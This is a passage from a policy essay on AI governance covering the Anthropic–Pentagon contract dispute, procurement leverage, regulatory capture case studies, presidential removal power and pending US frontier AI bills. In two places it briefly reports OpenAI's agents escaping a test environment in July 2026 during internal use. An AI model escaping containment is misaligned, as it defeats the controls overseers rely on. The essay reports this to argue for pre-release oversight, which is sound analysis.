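For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts, but the California ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Since 2018, Morse noted, the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

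### Who decides what the limits mean

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. By 2 March Altman had posted an amendment on social media. The new wording, which Tillipman quotes, forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

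On paper, OpenAI's limits resemble the ones that the Pentagon had just rejected from Anthropic. Tillipman explains the difference by asking who interprets them.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, as far as it disclosed them |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by existing law and Pentagon policy |
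| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic wanted to enforce it | The government |
| Technical means of enforcement | None after deployment | Monitoring and filters that OpenAI runs in the cloud |

OpenAI's limits mostly refer to laws and policies that the government interprets and applies. The company says its contract fixes those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, but outsiders cannot check how that works without the full text. OpenAI did not disclose whether the deal was a standard contract or an "other transaction". If the Pentagon reads a surveillance law more broadly next year, OpenAI can object, but any dispute procedure would probably end long after the surveillance had happened.

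The word "intentionally" also leaves room for dispute. If an analyst asks the model to trace a foreign smuggling network, the output might include detailed profiles of forty Americans who bought from it. OpenAI might call that domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon could call it a by-product of foreign intelligence. Tillipman argues that without a definition, or a procedure for handling such by-products, the exception could leave the rule with little effect.

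The last row of the table covers enforcement. Anthropic's restrictions were clearer, but the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, where its own filters and cleared staff can check that nobody crosses its red lines. If that is true, OpenAI may be better able to prevent a forbidden use, although its contract forbids less.

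The filters might not stay in place if OpenAI and the Pentagon disagreed over them. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the filters blocked something that the "any lawful use" standard allows. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would want them removed. Altman told his employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would persuade the government to put up with OpenAI's safeguards.

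The Pentagon has a serious case for keeping such decisions to itself. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A military that bought from five developers might have to fight under five sets of private rules, which the companies could change at each contract renewal. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them when it needed an exception to a restriction. Judge Lin noted that this was an offer to relax the restrictions, but an officer facing incoming missiles could hardly wait for a supplier's approval.

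These arguments are strongest against a company that claims a say over particular operations. Anthropic denied wanting that, and part of its objection was about what its product was fit to do. A manufacturer that will not certify its helicopter for flying in ice may inconvenience the military, but it is not setting military policy. The Pentagon could also have changed suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. The department's right to decide how it fights therefore explains why it might end the contract, but not why it tried to stop unrelated companies from using Claude.

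Surveillance is harder to limit by contract, because "lawful" is a weak limit where the law doesn't yet address what the technology can do. Neither a defence secretary nor a software company is well placed to decide how closely the state may watch its own citizens. Tillipman would leave these questions to Congress and the courts. A contract with one supplier doesn't bind the next, and the public has no part in writing it.

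### How much leverage the money gives

The $200 million agreement gave the government limited financial leverage. The amount was a ceiling over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion when it announced a funding round in February 2026.

$100 million ÷ $14,000 million ≈ 0.7 per cent

The company has grown since, so the share is probably smaller now. A developer can survive losing less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and may accept that loss to avoid a condition it considers dangerous.

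Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the blacklisting could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the most that the contract could have paid in a year. Anthropic had reason to stress the harm, but the government did not rebut its estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is separate from the Pentagon.

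Some of that pressure continues after a court order, because a cautious contractor may drop a supplier it is still free to use. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

The contract price also leaves out some of the benefits to the developer. Anthropic took 18 months to obtain top-secret clearance, which lets it bid for work that most competitors cannot. Having a military customer also reassures banks and hospitals that a product is secure. Turning the Pentagon down can bring prestige too, as Claude's rise in the App Store showed. Some customers and employees evidently preferred a developer that had done so.

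A government that cannot work without a product has trouble threatening to stop buying it. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that federal agencies reach Claude through Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock as well as Palantir. Developers also write software with Claude's coding tool, and nobody can reliably identify that code afterwards. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw. A supplier's threat to leave may therefore also carry little weight.

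### Civilian buyers

Civilian agencies gave up most of their price leverage in 2025, when developers competed to offer them products for almost nothing. That August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to each federal agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic also asked $1, and Google asked 47 cents per agency. The offers saved taxpayers money and let officials try the products, but an agency that pays a dollar can hardly punish a supplier by withholding payment. The developers also gained users who may find it hard to stop using the products when the price rises.

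The GSA then tried to obtain by rule what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. Its draft clause of early 2026 would have required suppliers to license their AI for "all lawful purposes". Under the clause, systems also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected together with three other organisations. EFF read the text as an order to disable any safeguard that might interfere with a government request, and warned that the provisions would become standard in federal contracts if the GSA adopted them.

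The draft has a reasonable purpose. A tax office should not discover during filing season that its software refuses to analyse a certain kind of return because the supplier has changed its mind. But few federal laws require particular safeguards in AI models, so most of the safeguards developers build in are "discretionary". A clause aimed at political or moral objections could also cover a safeguard against writing malicious code. A narrower text could have required suppliers to disclose their restrictions before the sale and give notice of changes.

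California has used procurement for the opposite purpose. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to develop certifications that would require companies selling AI to the state to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also provides for California to make its own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk. Explaining a safeguard is less demanding than passing a test of it, so the certifications' value depends largely on whether the state checks the explanations.

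AI often reaches government without passing through the purchasing office, which rules of this kind rely on. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), an interview study of employees in seven American cities by Johnson and colleagues, found that much of the cities' AI had bypassed the conventional purchasing process. A department may accept a free trial, pay a sum too small to require a tender, or find that a supplier has added AI to software the city bought years ago. In each case, the city may end up with AI without anyone writing a specification or negotiating a right to inspect. The interviews cannot show how common this is nationally, but the routes are ordinary, and a price of $1 makes them easier to use.

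### What buying power can reach

Procurement is attractive as a way to impose safety requirements mainly because officials already have the legal authority to set conditions on what they buy, and they can use it quickly. Hegseth gave his department 180 days to change its AI contracts, whereas a new regulator would take years to set up. A different defence secretary could use the same power to demand incident reports, or independent tests of every model before delivery. A government customer can also get better inspection rights than AISI has, because it can insist on them before it pays. It can always stop using a model without having to prove that the developer broke a law.

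Contracting is fast partly because it can leave out the public. Agencies that make regulations must normally publish a draft and consider public comments, and Goodwin and Salem observe that purchasing lacks many of these protections. The GSA received comments on its draft clause, but the Pentagon and OpenAI agreed on terms for domestic surveillance within days, and the public learned some of the wording from Altman's posts.

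A contract also binds only those who sign it. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A buyer that wants fewer safeguards can play developers off against each other, and one that wants more may lose the strongest developer to other customers. A developer with no government customers has no government purchasing conditions to meet.

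Even a developer that signs a government contract accepts conditions only on what the government buys. The Pentagon bought Claude Gov, a version made for national security users, and learned little from testing it about the models Anthropic was still training. OpenAI was running its agents internally when they escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and a buyer of ChatGPT would normally have no right to inspect that internal work. Some of the most serious risks arise at this stage, before there is a product to sell.

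Congress could make purchasing rules more durable and more public. Goodwin and Salem cite Section 889 of a 2019 defence law, which restricts federal purchases from certain Chinese companies. Agencies implemented it through published regulations. Goodwin and Salem propose a similar law to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to make the Pentagon certify that it does not use AI for those purposes. Such a law would bind every supplier and stop a defence secretary from bargaining the limit away. It would still reach developers only through their government sales, leaving a regulator to oversee what they build and release for everyone else.

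## Keeping the promoter, the buyer and the regulator apart

A government that sets up an AI regulator will still buy AI and want its AI companies to do well, so it has to decide how separate to keep the regulator from the officials who buy AI and promote the industry. Governments have faced this choice in other industries, usually after a disaster. Regulators in those industries had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote the industry and to police it. Politicians split the two jobs, with mixed results.

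### Capture, and how to prove it

The usual argument for separation is that a regulator close to an industry ends up serving it. The economist George Stigler gave this argument its best-known form in 1971. The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so every industry has a reason to seek influence over it. Companies that each stand to gain millions from a rule will organise to get it, while customers who each lose a few dollars may not notice. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and benefit most from it, for example when it keeps out new competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea.

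Stigler's theory predicts that large AI developers would welcome an expensive licence if smaller rivals could not afford one. Some large developers have called for regulation, but a developer sincerely worried about safety would do the same, so the calls alone are weak evidence for the theory.

Carpenter and Moss object to reading an industry's motives from the results of a regulation. Any regulation makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

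1. Define the public interest in the case, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Much of the famous evidence for regulatory capture does not meet this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the regulator would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have long quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it contains only a prediction by an interested party. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry until its abolition, probably comes closest to meeting the standard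 in full, though they have doubts about that case too.

The paper accepts that its test will miss some real cases, since companies rarely write down an intention to corrupt a regulator. A legislature needs less proof than the test requires to separate two jobs, but it does need some reason to think that separation will help.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that the commission's safety programme was too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from a meltdown (Carrigan, 2012, *Structured to Fail?*). In 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate energy research agency.

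Five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The new regulator had inherited its staff from the old one, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived, even though Congress had changed the agency's duties. The commission also found that the regulator was too preoccupied with licensing plants to give enough attention to safety as a whole.

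More recent critics have made the opposite complaint. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, arguing that it guarded against remote risks without regard to the harm its caution caused. According to his order, only two of the reactors the commission had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The regulator can't be the whole explanation, because utilities also cancelled plants when demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose. But an agency with only a safety duty does have some reason to be too cautious, since it takes the blame for an accident and gets no credit for the electricity a new plant would have supplied. In 2024, half a century after separating promotion from regulation, Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

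### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people, and critics said the FAA had been too lenient with a fast-growing airline. That autumn Congress removed promotion from the agency's duties. In their report, the legislators said they did not mean to change the FAA's organisation or functions, but to address a public perception that promoting the industry conflicted with regulating it.

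In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on its behalf, under a delegation system that Congress had encouraged. In 2020 investigators for the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

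By then the FAA had not had a duty to promote aviation for more than twenty years. Its dependence on Boeing's engineers seems a more likely cause, and Congress responded with a law that tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. An AI regulator modeled on the FAA, as Amodei proposes, would have the same problem from the start, because many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model work for the developers.

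### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, sold offshore drilling leases, collected the revenue and regulated offshore safety. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and spilled several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama criticized a "scandalously close relationship" between the oil companies and the agency. Within about a month of the explosion, the department announced that it would break up the agency, and by October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

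Carrigan doubts that the combination of roles explains much of what went wrong. The agency already separated some of its functions internally, and much of the pressure to drill came from elected politicians. A 1995 law gave companies relief on deep-water drilling, and a 2006 law required the agency to lease almost six million acres within a year. Inspectors' budgets lagged as drilling moved into deeper water and inexperienced companies entered the Gulf. In the 1990s the Clinton administration gave the agency awards for the kind of cooperative regulation that critics later called lax.

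The public had moved the same way. In a 1990 Gallup poll, almost four times as many respondents put environmental protection ahead of economic growth as put growth first, but by early 2010 more people favoured growth. A separate safety agency would have faced the same voters, Congress and president. The oil industry may well have lobbied for the laws that encouraged drilling, but splitting up the agency would not have stopped the lobbying.

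In 2016 Congress's audit office reported that restructuring the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced its rules.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the meltdown at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an inquiry commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. By August 2011, the government had planned to move safety regulation to the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further in a 2012 law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a legally independent commission attached to that ministry. The law also restricted the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power,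 so they had less reason to worry about offending a future boss.

Japan offers the best evidence for separation among the four cases. In 2016 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency credited the new regulator with independence and transparency but called for better inspections. In 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might run beneath it.

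This strictness slowed the return of nuclear power. Japan had 54 reactors before the disaster, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Power companies complained that safety reviews took years, but the regulator was only partly responsible, because courts and local governments also held up some restarts. Whether Japan went too slowly depends on how one weighs years of imported gas and coal against the risk of another meltdown. A safety regulator has no mandate to make that trade-off, so someone else in government has to make it openly.

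### What separation costs

Carrigan also tested the case for separation on a broad set of US federal agencies, using the White House budget office's ratings of their programmes. Regulators that had other important jobs did worse at meeting their goals. The ratings are only a rough guide to safety, though, because they measure success against each programme's own goals. His later *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) attributes much of the trouble with multiple mandates to agencies having to take conflicting stances towards the same people, as an office that must both court and penalise Corvane would.

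Even so, Carrigan found that dividing the roles can be worse than combining them when both depend on the same knowledge. In 2010 Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, argued that examining banks helped the Fed set monetary policy, and that central banking made its examiners more expert. Critics answered that officials on site at Lehman Brothers had failed to stop the bank from hiding its debts. As a compromise, Congress left supervision with the Fed, under a new vice chairman for supervision, and gave consumer protection to a bureau formally inside the Fed but with its own presidentially appointed head.

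Carrigan's mathematical model gives one reason combined agencies sometimes do better. A politician must divide resources between two goals before knowing how hard each will be to reach. Two separate agencies are largely stuck with that division, while a combined agency can move people once it sees what has happened. This flexibility is of little use when the same events help or hurt both goals. It is most useful when events affect the goals in unrelated ways, but confusion about priorities also does more damage then, because the agency may move people to the wrong job.

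A leap in AI capability would probably make promotion easier and policing harder. The deep-water boom in the Gulf had a similar effect, raising revenue while stretching the safety inspectors. In the model, confusion about priorities is especially harmful when events help one goal and hinder the other. If anything, this favours separating promotion from policing for AI, though a model this simple can't settle the matter.

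The objection about expertise is strongest for technical work. CAISSI is already small, and splitting it into a partnership laboratory and a regulatory one would leave both weak. Partners, buyers and regulators can all use the same machines and test results. Deciding whether a result shows a violation takes far fewer people than testing does, so a government can share its testers and still assign that decision to different people.

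A government with one negotiator can trade contracts for safety, and defenders of combined roles also argue that separating the roles would lose this leverage. But the Pentagon used its contracts to demand fewer restrictions. A government could keep the useful part of this leverage by barring agencies from buying any model the regulator has ordered a developer to hold back. The ban would reinforce the regulator's decision, but the buyers would have no part in making it.

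### The Commerce Department and the EU AI Office

The main bills before Congress in December 2026 would put a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, outlines a system for reporting dangerous capabilities that would also be in the department. Its export-control bureau would receive the reports, and CAISI (now CAISSI) would do the technical evaluation. Mehta notes that neither body has a mandate to compel reports or enforce anything, and that CAISI's 2025 shift towards standards and innovation would be an obstacle to any safety-reporting duty.

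The Commerce Department exists to help American business. One of its bureaus promotes exports and another restricts them, under the same secretary. A safety regulator there would be in much the same position as Japan's was inside its industry ministry. But the department already has testers and export lawyers whom a new agency would need years to recruit. If Congress wants to keep these staff together, it could model the regulator on the consumer bureau at the Fed, with its own head and budget and decisions that the Commerce secretary cannot reverse.

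The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, also has a dual role. It enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, but when the Commission set it up in 2024, it had units for research and innovation as well as for regulation and safety. In 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

The conflict of interest works differently in Europe because most frontier developers are foreign. The Commission has little reason to protect OpenAI's profits, but it may hesitate to burden a European challenger such as Mistral, and American companies may suspect that it goes easier on local ones. The EU could use the same arrangement for AI as it does for medicines, where the European Medicines Agency evaluates a drug and publishes its assessment, and the Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation.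 If an AI agency published its advice, outsiders could at least see when the Commission departed from it.

### When the government owns shares

Government stakes in AI companies were still an unsettled idea in the summer of 2026. On 2 July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described OpenAI's talks as early and noted rising political pressure. Four days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

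A small percentage can be a large sum. Suppose Corvane is worth $500 billion and the government owns 5 per cent, or $25 billion. If a safety order cuts the share price by 4 per cent, the public's stake loses $1 billion.

$500 billion × 0.05 × 0.04 = $1 billion

That is a hundred times CAISSI's annual budget. People can see the loss in the price the same afternoon, but they can't see that a disaster was prevented.

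The government's incentives also depend on which companies it holds stakes in. With equal stakes in every leading developer, it would have a reason to go easy on the whole industry but less reason to favour one company. With a stake in OpenAI and none in Anthropic, it would gain if its regulator delayed Anthropic's model and customers switched to OpenAI, so even an honest decision against Anthropic would look suspicious.

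In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, through the Commerce Department. The government has limited influence over the company because it didn't take a board seat, but it still gains when the share price rises. If a government accepts shares in an AI developer, it should put them in a fund outside the department that houses the regulator. The fund's managers should have no access to unpublished safety findings. This would protect the regulator and prevent the managers from trading on the findings, which would cheat other investors.

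### Ministers, money, people and information

Putting the regulator under a different minister is the simplest safeguard. If the industry minister wants a model released and the safety minister does not, they have to resolve the disagreement in cabinet, where more people will know about it. If one ministry handled both roles, a single official could settle the matter quickly.

A separate minister is little use if the regulator has to ask its opponents for money. Caputo (2024) explains in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the Federal Reserve funds itself with interest on government securities. An AI regulator will not have a bond portfolio, but a statute could fund it with a fixed-rate levy on developers. The levy should rise as the developers grow, or the regulator could end up like the offshore inspectors, with more to inspect and too few people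 to do it.

Limits on officials moving between the regulator and industry are harder to get right. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and left for a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They call capture plausible in such cases but not proven. A waiting period before officials may join a company they regulated would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, without requiring anyone to prove a motive.

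Banning an AI regulator from hiring people from developers would be a mistake, because it would shut out much of the expertise the regulator needs. New staff could instead sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. Mehta similarly suggests that laboratory staff could rotate, under recusal rules, through the expert groups that would respond to reports of dangerous capabilities. The groups would still be independent of the companies whose reports they receive.

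Information barriers limit who can see what. Corvane will be more open with government testers if it knows that a rough early result won't reach the officials negotiating its next contract. Carrigan warns that internal barriers also make cooperation harder. A complete barrier would be dangerous, because a tester who finds that a model can guide an attack on a hospital has to be able to tell the regulator. The law could list the findings that testers must pass on and let them keep ordinary faults between themselves and the developer, so that the developer knows the terms before it shares anything.

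### Protection from dismissal

In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) treat a regulator's relationship with its political overseers as a separate design question. An agency can have a single job, its own building and its own budget, and still do what the president wants because he can dismiss its head.

For ninety years American law offered a partial answer by limiting the president's power to dismiss some regulators. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt because the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its members did not have to answer to the president as executive officers did. Dozens of agencies now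 have similar protections in their statutes.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct. According to the ABA Journal, the U.S. Supreme Court also let him remove members of other agencies, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, before it had decided whether such dismissals were lawful. On 29 June 2026 it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that they were, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove those who use it on his behalf. The Court counted the FTC's work of writing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power.

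The majority argued in part that presidential control of regulators improves accountability, because voters then know whom to blame. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice and that the historical record is far more divided than the majority allowed. The ruling raises a further difficulty for AI, because the president also directs the agencies that buy it and those that promote it. Even if Congress carefully separates regulating, buying and promoting AI, the president can now dismiss the people in charge of all three.

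The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, could stay in office while her case continued. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had not let her argue her side before it fired her. Ballotpedia noted that whether Trump has good enough cause to remove her still depends partly on the facts. The exception rests on the Fed's distinct history, which the Court connects to the early national banks, and a new AI regulator could hardly claim a similar history.

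A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better argument for protection against dismissal by the president than one that could stop a release, though no court has decided such a case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Congress could create both kinds of body. The president could dismiss the head of the one that could stop releases, but the testers would keep their jobs and could tell the public what they had found. The ruling concerns only the president's powers, so it does not prevent a state such as California from protecting the head of its own AI regulator.

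The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. A statute can require a regulator to follow set procedures before it changes a rule, so that a new head cannot simply cancel the old one's work. It can also require a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. But a president who can dismiss every minority member, as Trump did at the FTC, may get around a supermajority rule unless the law counts empty seats toward the total.

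Such rules can also leave a regulator unable to act. For AI, the effect would depend on what the law allows in the meantime. If Corvane needs approval before it releases a model, a commission without a quorum keeps the model off the market, but Corvane can release it while the seats are empty if the law only requires that the commission not object.

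## Setting up a public regulator with power to stop a release

A legislature that gives a regulator power to stop a release must decide whether a developer may sell a model while the regulator has not made a decision. It must also decide whom the law covers, what triggers a review, who tests the model and against what standard, how a developer can appeal, and who pays. In early December 2026, the US Congress had three proposals that differed on these questions.

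*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a July bill she worked on with Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new one. Sen. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (press release, Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

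Hashim and his co-authors give liability terms and a starting date only for SAFE.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Standard | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval under a licensing system | Safety standards set by government |
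| Stop power | Government may block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary may block a release or issue an emergency halt |
| Liability | Not compared | Not compared | Developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Starting date | Not compared | Not compared | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

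An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to check developers against publicly set goals.

Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three and call the 18-month wait its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its rules would start in September 2028. None of the proposals can pass quickly, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and sponsors must then reintroduce their bills.

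### The laws already in force

The EU AI Office already has a form of power to stop a release. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

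Under the Act, the Office, acting for the Commission, can first demand documents from the developer. If these do not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then request that the developer repair, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

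A developer can sell a model in Europe without the Office's approval, so the Office will usually be dealing with a model that people already use. The Office also has a small staff for the job. In 2025 the Commission said it had more than 125 people, who covered innovation policy as well as safety.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. It sets no minimum level of safety, so a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied. No state official can use the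 law to stop a model's release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. In June 2025 the legislature passed a stronger version that banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes, and the final Act has no such ban. Illinois has also passed a frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

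CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on that approach and notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. The consensus may partly reflect what the industry and governors would accept, since the New York ban did not survive. The effect of the disclosure laws depends on how officials implement them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

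The penalties differ more than the duties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, so it would have earned that amount in less than 40 minutes. A fine of 3 per cent of its yearly revenue would be $420 million.

Congress could still override the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended for three years state laws specifically regulating AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted one bill to include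 a federal power to block models, a legal duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws.

The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding substantive duties on catastrophic AI risks. A supporter, Rep. Scott Peters, praised it for replacing fifty sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Having to follow so many sets of rules is a fair concern for a company with few lawyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, answered that the override would begin at once, while the bill's market of private verifiers would take years to set up. In the meantime, neither level of government would have had working rules. A federal law could avoid that gap by leaving state rules in place at least until the federal regulator is operating.

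### Whom the law covers

Legislators want to cover the few companies that can build the most dangerous models without burdening thousands of others. They can decide which developers to cover based on computing power, revenue or research spending. California's SB 53 uses the first two. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

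Small companies have good reason to fear a licence. A safety team of thirty people is a minor expense for Corvane, but a start-up that had to hire one might fail to raise its next funding round. Large developers might welcome the burden, as Stigler's theory predicts. The July FRONTIER bill applied to companies with substantial spending on AI research and development, so that smaller companies would not face the same requirements. The Office of Rep. Obernolte gave this as a reason to support the bill.

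Size is an imperfect measure of danger, though. A small company can download a powerful open model and cheaply strip out its safeguards. A specialised biology model may need far less computing power than a chatbot and still help someone design a pathogen. Training also becomes more efficient, so models as capable as those once covered gradually fall below a threshold set in training operations. The EU lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. This power gives officials more discretion, but without it the law would not apply to some of the models it was written to cover.

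The EU Act covers any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A US law could do the same for the paid services of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its effect on downloadable models would be limited, because a regulator could order American websites to stop hosting them but could not retrieve the copies people already have. Reviewing these models is therefore much more useful before release than after.

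### What triggers a review

Frontier models can do damage before a company tries to sell them, which is when most product laws take effect. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 while the company was still using them internally, so a law triggered only by a public release could have taken effect too late.

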